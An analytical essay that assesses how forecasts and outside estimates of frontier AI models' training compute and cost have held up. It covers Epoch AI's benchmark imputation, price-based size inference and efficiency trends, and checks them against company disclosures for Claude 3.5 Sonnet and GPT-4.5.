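# How forecasts of frontier training costs built on open-model efficiency data have fared

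## What was forecast, and what counts as getting it right?

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini 2 and Anthropic's Claude 4 acquire their abilities in training, a computation that runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and chips are the largest expense in developing one. These models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Developers rarely publish how much computation or money a closed model took, so outsiders estimate both. Much of the data for these estimates comes from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release models with enough detail for anyone to calculate the computation used.

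The secrecy is fairly recent. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the total computation. OpenAI left all of this out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic do not publish these details for their flagship models either. On the competitive motive, Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that if most of the expense lies in finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. Anthropic conceded in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and offered some figures on how it allocates its own compute.

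Forecasters of AI progress use the outside estimates to measure how fast the inputs to AI are growing, then extend that trend to a future date. Investors want to know what the next model will cost. Before Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026, 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, listed the progression of training costs among the things to look for in the filing. In *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) discussed what the prospectus would have to show to justify a $965 billion valuation. Regulators have an interest too, because European law attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

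### Units and terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Nvidia's H800, a data-centre chip, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, and the share of that speed a real training run achieves is called utilization. At 30% utilization, 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips about 39 days and cost about $19 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu use a utilization of 15 to 35% for most of training and rents of $1.50 to $3.00, and across those ranges 10^25 FLOP could cost from $12 million to $56 million. An estimate in dollars is therefore subject to errors in utilization and rent as well as any error in the FLOP estimate.

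The final training run is the run that produced the released model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which shapes it into a usable assistant. Training compute is all the FLOP used in that run, which was about 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. R&D compute includes the final runs as well as experiments, the generation of synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, and the final runs behind its released models, including GPT-4.5, at about $500 million. Either figure could correctly be given as what OpenAI spent on developing models that year, though the first is ten times the second.

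Forecasters must also choose between amortized cost and cloud cost. The amortized cost of a run is the portion of the hardware's value it used up, plus energy. The cloud cost is the rent for the same chip-hours. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that cloud costs were about twice as high on average. For GPT-4, they estimated an amortized cost of $40 million and a cost of $800 million to buy the hardware.

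An open model is one whose weights (the numerical values it learned in training) anyone can download. The open models useful for estimation, such as Llama 3.1 405B, also have published training details. An open lineage is a series of such models from one developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen, in which Qwen-2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Qwen-2.5 72B about 7.9 × 10^24. Forecasters can try to infer from a lineage how algorithmic efficiency changes. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts, Costa (2026) describes algorithmic efficiency as the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. DeepSeek-V2, for example, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its test scores matched what Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computation in AI, would have expected from a model trained with 4.6 times as much.

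### Forecasts, estimates and reconstructions

Published numbers about training compute differ in what the analyst could know at the time, though they look alike and people often quote them side by side.

A forecast is made before the model exists, and only claims of this kind test anyone's ability to predict. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cited a bolder forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two years. Robi Rahman and David Owen of Epoch AI, whose work Costa cites, found in 2024 that the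 training compute of notable models had been doubling roughly every six months. That trend becomes a forecast of compute only when someone extends it into the future.

An estimate made after a model's release, but before any disclosure, is easier than a forecast. When Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the model was already available and its test scores were public. An accurate estimate would show that the method works for released models, but not that it can predict compute before release.

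A reconstruction comes later still, after a company has disclosed relevant information. Denain and Wu took the R&D spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market listing documents and estimated how much of it had gone into final training runs. Such reconstructions may give the best available picture of what happened, but they should not be credited as predictions, because the analyst already knew part of the answer.

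The table lists the main claims that include a number or a threshold. The Epoch AI entries are as of about mid-2025.

| Author and date | Kind of claim | Quantity | Reliance on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Forecast | Costliest announced run: about $1 billion by start of 2027 | Partial: trend through 41 models, open and closed |
| Amodei, 2024 | Forecast | One run: about $1 billion in 2024, up to $10 billion within two years | None stated |
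| Rahman and Owen, 2024 | Trend, if extended | Training compute doubles about every six months | Partial: notable models, open and closed |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Estimate after release | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Heavy |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Estimate after release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Heavy, with a company remark on cost |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Estimate after release | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Slight: company remarks on cost |
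| Epoch AI, 2025 | Estimate after release | Claude Sonnet 4: 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP; Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Indirect, through Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Estimate after release | Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro: above 10^25 FLOP, no figure | Slight |

The GPT-4.5 figure depends most on open models. Epoch AI obtained it by benchmark imputation, which estimates a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve based on models whose compute is known, such as the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The Claude Opus 4 figure depends on open models only indirectly. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose figure came from the curve, and that it might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3.

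Epoch AI declined to impute a number for Gemini 2.0 Pro because efficiency improves over time. A newer model reaches a given score with less compute, so the curve would overestimate its compute. This objection seems fair, but it applies equally to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about three weeks after Gemini 2.0 Pro. If it holds, the GPT-4.5 estimate should be too high, which can be checked against the actual figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro posed a separate difficulty because it reasons at length before answering, which raises its scores without additional training.

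### How to score a claim

Training compute spans many orders of magnitude, so a ratio describes an error better than a difference does. The error factor is the estimate divided by the outcome or the outcome divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. A perfect estimate has an error factor of 1, and an estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP has an error factor of 2 if the true figure is either 3 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26.

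Epoch AI tested its method by holding back models of known compute and inferring their compute from test scores. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error factor of 2 on a closed model would therefore be about what Epoch led readers to expect, while a factor of 6 would be a failure by its own standard.

Forecasts should also be judged on whether the stated interval contained the outcome and how wide that interval was. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI gave a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold spread that the outcome could easily fall within. Its range for Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, is a little more demanding. GPT-4.5 has only the label "low-precision". Cottier and colleagues gave a 90% interval for their growth rate (2.0 to 2.9 times a year) but none for their billion-dollar forecast. Extending the two ends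 of that interval from March 2023 to the start of 2027 gives roughly $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, which seems a reasonable range to judge the forecast against.

Finally, an estimate should be more accurate than a simple extrapolation, or the work that went into it added nothing. For example, doubling Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 every six months until the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some five times the figure from benchmark imputation. The two cannot both be close, so even a rough figure for the actual compute would help to choose between them.

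Costa recommends that forecasters fix their backtest in advance, including how they will score it. The claims in the table had no such protocol, so anyone who scores them now has to decide which definition of cost or compute the author meant, and that leaves some room to score them generously.

### What can serve as the outcome

The best evidence is what companies put in audited accounts or state about their own models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, also counts because a company is legally liable for what it puts in a prospectus, although the half-year figures in one are usually unaudited. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion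 in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the 2026 sum went to R&D and that less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

These numbers are reliable, but they measure the wrong quantity. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, within the half-year that the $2.334 billion covers, but that total doesn't show how much went into those two models. Some of their cost would also have come in earlier months, which Denain and Wu allow for by matching a period's spending to the models released one quarter later. The choice of months matters a great deal for a company growing this fast. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter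 of 2026 alone. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

Company statements can be about a single model, but they tend to be vague. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which could mean $20 million or $50 million, so we can use his statement to measure a forecast's error only to within a factor of about 2.5. A company's notification to a regulator is also self-reported, and may show only that a model exceeds a legal threshold.

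Suppliers' filings and press reports come next. According to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus discloses an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month, but Google's and Amazon's filings include their larger arrangements with Anthropic only within broader totals. Even when the price of a capacity contract is disclosed, it doesn't show how much a training run cost. Press figures vary in quality even within one dataset. For the Anthropic figures in its breakdown of spending at three AI companies, Epoch AI relied on reporting by The Information, some of which covered the company's own "optimistic" projections for 2025 rather than its results.

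Reports of a computing cluster's size are weaker evidence about a model, because the analyst must still guess how long the run lasted, how many of the chips it used and at what utilization. Outside estimates of a company's whole stock of chips are weaker still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* is suitably cautious, saying that OpenAI "almost certainly" had far more compute than Anthropic in 2025 and that SpaceXAI "probably" ranked last of the five leading labs. Estimates from satellite images are the weakest. An analyst infers a site's electrical power from its buildings and cooling equipment, the number of chips from the power, and the possible size of a training run from the chips, and each step adds error.

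Many of the "outcomes" available for scoring are therefore estimates too, sometimes from the same people who made the claim. The $500 million figure for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, so using it to score Epoch AI's number for GPT-4.5 would partly compare Epoch AI with itself. Agreement between two such numbers is weak evidence unless they rest on different data.

Costa's audit found few public figures for the training compute of closed AI systems. He selected 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, and looked for a public figure for each. All 35 open systems had one, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed release from 2026 in his sample. The sample was curated, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole. Costa also took his compute values largely from Epoch AI's database and a series derived from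 it, so the figures for the other eight closed systems do not amount to eight disclosures by developers.

Whether a model has a compute figure depends on who built it, when, and on what terms they released it, so models with known compute may differ systematically from those without. This is probably the more serious problem for anyone who reasons from open models to closed ones. Costa also checked how many systems had both a compute figure and a measurement by METR, an evaluation group that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Only seven did, all of them closed, because METR had measured none of the 35 open systems, and 19 of the 26 closed systems it had measured lacked a compute figure.

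## How do open models yield a number for a closed model?

Analysts can use open models to estimate figures for a closed model if they have something that outsiders can observe in both. Benchmark imputation uses test scores. The price and speed at which a company serves a model give some indication of its size. Analysts can also use release dates, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. These three methods depend on open models to different degrees, and only benchmark imputation directly produces an estimate in FLOP.

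### What makes compute "known"

All three routes start from models whose training compute an outsider can calculate, usually with this rule:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Running a model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the same figure as in Meta's paper.

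Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database, counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its compute elevenfold.

Even for open models, the estimate is not always exact. The rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3 70B. Meta also reported 6.4 million chip-hours, from which Epoch AI calculated 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP by assuming 43% utilization. Epoch AI entered a value in between, 7.9 × 10^24, in one of its datasets. Some entries are less certain. The same dataset lists 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a version of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, but according to the note, the parameter count is a speculative outside figure with no source. Epoch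 AI gives the same FLOP figure for another version of GLM-4 and labels it "high-precision".

### Reading compute off test scores

For benchmark imputation, Epoch AI first collects scores on tests such as MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. It needs scores both for the closed model and for a group of models with known compute. For each benchmark it then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores of the known models. A sigmoid of the usual kind looks like this, where x is the logarithm of training compute:

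score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Fitting the curve sets m, the point where it is halfway up, and k, its steepness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the floor and ceiling may not be 0% and 100%, because random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below full marks.

To estimate a closed model's compute, the analyst runs the curve backwards:

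x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

This works best in the middle of the curve. If the curve runs from 0% to 100%, a gain from 95% to 97% moves the estimate more than six times as far, on the logarithmic scale, as a gain from 50% to 52%. So a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved isn't much use for telling them apart.

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from each benchmark and takes the median, because a single test would be very noisy. On the hardest subset of GPQA, according to Epoch AI, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, at least above 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with a standard error of 3 points, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute. Training after the main run can also change scores a lot. The September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58%, and the February version scored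 45%. Taken at face value, this gap would imply that the later version took twelve times as much compute, which seems very unlikely.

To account for efficiency, Epoch AI fits a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and keeps only those other models that score at least as well for their compute. Older models such as Llama 2 needed more compute for a given score, so including them would raise every estimate. The closed models may be well above this minimum efficiency, and Epoch AI thought it likely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more efficient than the Llama 3 series.

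The bias that remains is easy to write down. If a developer needs only 1/e as much compute as the reference models to reach the same score, then

imputed compute = e × actual compute

The overestimate that kept Epoch AI from imputing a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro is an example of this. If the field's efficiency doubles between the last reference model and a newer one, the newer model will look as if it took twice as much compute as it did. More benchmarks won't help, because the greater efficiency raises the scores on all of them. The analyst has to refit the curve with newer open models or guess e.

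Developers also differ in compute efficiency at any given date. DeepSeek-V2 came out within three weeks of Llama 3 70B and used about an eighth of the compute by Epoch AI's figures, but scored 42% on the same GPQA questions, compared with Llama's 38%. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found clear evidence of such developer-specific advantages. At the frontier, however, higher training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. This is somewhat encouraging for imputation, since the closed models of interest are mostly frontier models, but the reference group remains a concern because few open models are at the frontier.

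Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, part of a high score comes from computation done while answering. The extra training that teaches a model to reason can also be very cheap relative to the gains. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was "enough to get huge gains". On a curve fitted to ordinary models, such a jump in scores could look like a several-fold increase in the whole training run, which would cost tens of millions of dollars for a leading model. Someone could in principle fit a separate curve to open reasoning models, but would have to account for how long each model reasons.

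Epoch AI warns against using imputed figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because imputing them requires assuming that relationship. For the same reason, the imputed figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't show whether Anthropic trains more efficiently than Meta.

### How imputation did on models of known compute

Epoch AI's test on models with known compute left out four models one at a time, then the three Llama 3 models together. The error factors here are derived from its figures.

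| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6, too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1, too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9, too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5, too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1, too low |
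| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2, too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2, too high |

The plain average of the seven factors in the table is 2.2, which matches the mean Epoch AI reports, so the reported mean seems to be based on seven estimates of six models. That is a very small sample for a 90% interval, and the stated interval (1.1 to 5.0) is only slightly wider than the range of the seven errors.

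Leaving out the whole Llama family is probably the most realistic test. When an analyst estimates a closed model, the curve usually includes no other models from that developer, so it doesn't reflect how the developer chooses data or tunes for benchmarks. The errors in this test also average 2.2. The estimates are sensitive to the choice of reference models. Removing the two smaller Llamas raised the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B from 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

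Five of the seven estimates are too high. The largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, the model with the most unusual efficiency for its time, as expected from the argument about e. If OpenAI and Anthropic were about as efficient as Meta in 2024, the imputed figures for their models should be good to within a factor of two or so, but if they were more like DeepSeek, the figures could be four or five times too high. The test can't show which is closer to the truth, because all six models are open. None of the six took more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate for a larger closed model such as GPT-4.5 is an extrapolation beyond the range tested.

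### Inferring size from price and speed

A larger model has to do more arithmetic and move more data for each token it produces, so it costs more to run and is slower on the same chips. Several companies compete to serve the same open models, and their prices give some idea of what a model of known size costs to run. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reports that the cheapest offers were $0.03 per million tokens for models with 8 billion parameters, $0.20 for 70 billion and $0.90 for Llama's 405 billion. The best-fitting line has a fixed cost of $0.03 plus $0.02 for every 10 billion parameters.

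In principle, an analyst could use this line to estimate a closed model's size from its price. The method can be tested on models whose size is public. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* also gives median prices of about $0.70 for Llama 3.1 70B and $3.50 for the 405B model. Those prices alone would imply 335 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, which are 4.8 and 4.3 times the real sizes. The most expensive provider charged $2.90 for the 70B model, which would make it look twenty times its real size.

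It may be better to compare a closed model's price with the typical price of an open one. For GPT-4o, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $10 per million output tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, typically cost $3.50 per million tokens. If price is proportional to parameter count, GPT-4o's input price suggests about 290 billion parameters and its output price about 1.2 trillion. The analyst then has to allow for OpenAI's profit margin. If OpenAI's markup was three times that of a typical Llama provider, the input price suggests just under 100 billion parameters. It would be hard to justify choosing three over two or five, and the estimate falls in proportion as the assumed markup rises.

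Ege Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, added speed to the comparison. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 output tokens per second. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at about 55 at most and cost $30 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used an internal model of serving costs to estimate how fast and cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 could run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. In his estimates, only a model much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably be served at over 100 tokens per second. He put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters in total, and said that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

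Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic served it at around 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient setup might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money, so Erdil's guess depends on the assumption that Anthropic charged a significant markup.

These estimates are based mainly on GPT-4, which Erdil put at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never published its size. Open models are supporting evidence. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B both had better overall benchmark scores than the original GPT-4, which shows that a much smaller model could be that good.

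Erdil estimated only model size. To estimate training compute, an analyst also needs the number of training tokens, along with the active parameters, and can't infer the token count from price. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion. The two models are the same size and should cost about the same to serve, but the newer one took more than seven times as much compute to train. Erdil names training small models on more data as a major reason why frontier models had shrunk.

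The usual remedy is to use an open model's token count. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion parameters, all active, and trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's imputed figure is 3.6 × 10^25. The agreement means very little, because the calculation more or less assumes that Sonnet was Llama 3.1 405B. If only a quarter of the parameters were active, the result would drop to 9 × 10^24. If GPT-4o had 100 billion active parameters, the same token count would give about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Epoch AI imputed from its scores. Matching the imputed figure would take 63 trillion tokens, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 170 trillion.

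Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, makes the accounting harder still because it isn't obvious whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's. Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled. The following month, Amodei said that no larger or more expensive model had any part in Sonnet's training. Erdil's guess about Sonnet was wrong, and it is one of the few in this area that a company has answered directly.

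Newer methods try to measure a model's size without using prices. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of price-based estimates at a factor of two or more, which looks optimistic given how much providers' prices for the same Llama model vary. Li's alternative relies on a model needing a certain number of parameters to store a given number of facts. The test has 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, and Li ran it on 201 models. Cautious models that refuse to answer appear smaller than they are. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates size from how accurately a model has memorised well-known texts. Nikolić calibrated the method on open models and obtained lower bounds on the size of closed ones.

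Both methods depend heavily on open models. Their estimates should be less easily distorted than those based on prices, because no profit margin is involved. However, the methods don't supply the inputs the compute formula needs. Training compute depends on active parameters, but Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge follows total parameters more closely (an R² of 0.67, against 0.41 for active parameters, where 1 is a perfect fit). Neither method gives a token count.

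### Extending an efficiency trend

The trend route needs the least information about the closed model. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, then t years after a model of known compute,

compute to match it = known compute / g^t

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024. If the compute needed to match its performance falls by a factor of g = 4 each year, matching it two years later would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With g = 1.7, it would take 1.3 × 10^25, more than five times as much. Errors in g compound each year, so this method is only useful over short periods unless the analyst knows g well.

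Amodei supplied both of these values for g. The lower, 1.68 to be exact, came from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, and the higher was a guess at the current rate. The 2020 figure covers only algorithms, while the guess of 4 seems to include better hardware too. Better hardware reduces the cost of a FLOP but not the number of FLOP needed, so a g that includes it suits a trend in dollars but would make a FLOP estimate too low.

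In the same essay, Amodei used an example to argue that the low price of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, was not unusual. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, so at a fourfold gain a year, a model of equal quality should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a cost about 8 times lower would have been normal. He wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", even if one accepted its stated training cost of $6 million.

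Read literally, Amodei's sentence implies an upper limit on what Sonnet cost to train. If DeepSeek's $6 million was on trend at best, Sonnet cost at most 8 times as much, or $48 million, and probably less. Amodei had just declined to give an exact number and may not have meant the sentence to be read so precisely. Still, it is the clearest case of an open model's cost leading to a figure for a closed one, and it worked only because Amodei already knew what Sonnet cost.

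The formula gives the cost of matching an old model, which leading developers rarely aim to do. Amodei expected companies to put all their efficiency gains into smarter models and to keep spending more. An analyst forecasting the next flagship's compute has to either multiply the formula's result by an estimate of how much more capable the model will be, or ignore efficiency and extrapolate the growth in training compute. Either way, the forecast depends mostly on something other than open-model efficiency.

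### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu convert compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI puts the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running at 35% utilization, performs about 1.25 × 10^18 useful FLOP in an hour (3,600 seconds). At that rate, the run takes 28.9 million chip-hours and costs about $58 million at $2 per chip-hour.

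Other reasonable inputs change this figure a lot. Utilization of 35% is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu use for most of training, and across their full ranges for utilization and rent, the cost runs from $43 million to $202 million. They chose low utilization values because the H800 has slower memory and slower connections between chips than the H100. Epoch AI treats 30 to 50% as typical of large runs, and at 50% and $1.50 an hour, the same compute costs $30 million. Chips also run faster on 8-bit numbers than on the usual 16-bit ones, and the higher peak speed that Denain and Wu use for 8-bit runs lowers the cost from $58 million to $38 million. They assume utilization of no more than 20% for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, so the same number of FLOP costs more there.

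The formula can also estimate training compute from a reported cost, without using open models. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a reported cost of under €20 million, assumed €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% utilization, and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Amodei said that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", while the estimate is $58 million. That is too high by a factor of 1.2 if the true cost was $50 million and 2.9 if it was $20 million. The estimate is probably somewhat high, particularly if the $48 million cap from the comparison with DeepSeek holds. Imputation tends to err in that direction, but the excess could equally come from the assumed rent or utilization. Epoch AI itself seems to lean lower in its reasoning about Claude Opus 4, where it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "around 1-4e25 FLOP", and its own point estimate is near the top of that range.

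The Sonnet estimate counts as a successful prediction only if Epoch AI made it before Amodei's essay. Simon Willison, who writes a weblog about AI, dated the essay to 29 January 2025 and had not seen Sonnet's cost anywhere before. The method is older, since Epoch AI describes using it on the leading models of 2024. But the 3.6 × 10^25 figure appears beside Amodei's remark in an Epoch AI list from about mid-2025. One of Epoch AI's earlier datasets has no compute value for Sonnet, but that doesn't settle the question, because the dataset compares scores with compute and imputed values would not belong in it. Without a version dated before the essay, the figure shows that imputation is compatible with Amodei's remark, but it would be too generous to count it as a blind test that the method passed.

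## How close were the estimates for GPT-4.5?

GPT-4.5 is the best available test of benchmark imputation on a closed model, because outsiders have also estimated the size of its training run from hardware. OpenAI released the model, developed under the name Orion, on 27 February 2025. In the system card, a safety-testing document published with the model, OpenAI (2025) called it "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and said that it scaled pre-training further. The company did not disclose the model's parameter count, training tokens or training compute.

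### The estimate from test scores

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI imputed this figure from benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the figure is right, GPT-4.5 took about three times as much compute to train as GPT-4 and 1.7 times as much as GPT-4o.

The label "low-precision" leaves a lot of room for error. In its wider database, Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" ones and 30 for "speculative" ones. "Low-precision" is the middle of three labels in a different set, so it may mean something like a factor of 10. For GPT-4.5, that would allow anything from a third of GPT-4's compute to thirty times as much. Almost any result would fit that range, so the average error of 2.2 in the validation test is a more useful standard.

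Other entries in the list are hard to reconcile with the GPT-4.5 figure. Epoch AI explained its estimate for Claude Opus 4 by citing both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as examples of "next-generation" compute, although its estimate for Grok-3 is seven times its estimate for GPT-4.5. It also noted that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, performed better than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gave no estimate for GPT-4.1, but imputation would presumably have assigned it a larger training run than GPT-4.5.

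### The estimate from hardware

Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final training run to work out how OpenAI spent its 2024 compute budget. For GPT-4o and most other models, it estimated the training FLOP and converted them into dollars. For GPT-4.5, it based the cost on cluster size and the length of the run, because it had more evidence about those than about the FLOP.

The cluster is at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI put the number of H100 chips used at 40,000 to 100,000, based on satellite images and a third party's estimate. It thought the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and allowed 90 to 165 days for it. It assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

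The geometric mean of each range, which is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is about 63,200 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour:

chip-hours = 63,200 × 122 × 24 ≈ 1.85 × 10^8

cost = 1.85 × 10^8 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

training compute = 1.85 × 10^8 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI needed only chip-hours and the chip rental price to estimate the cost. Converting chip-hours to FLOP adds the assumptions that the run used 16-bit arithmetic and achieved 35% utilization.

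On these assumptions, the hardware estimate is 3.6 times the imputed figure. That error is within the method's 90% interval (1.1 to 5.0), but it is still a poor result. Among the models of known compute, only DeepSeek-V2 had a larger error, and that was an overestimate. The largest underestimate in the test was by a factor of 2.1.

The low end of the hardware range, 40,000 chips for 90 days, gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still 1.7 times the imputed figure. The high end gives 4.9 × 10^26, or 7.7 times the imputed figure. Chip count and duration are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 1.3 × 10^26 to 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The same calculation for cost, including the uncertainty in rent, gives about $205 million to $750 million.

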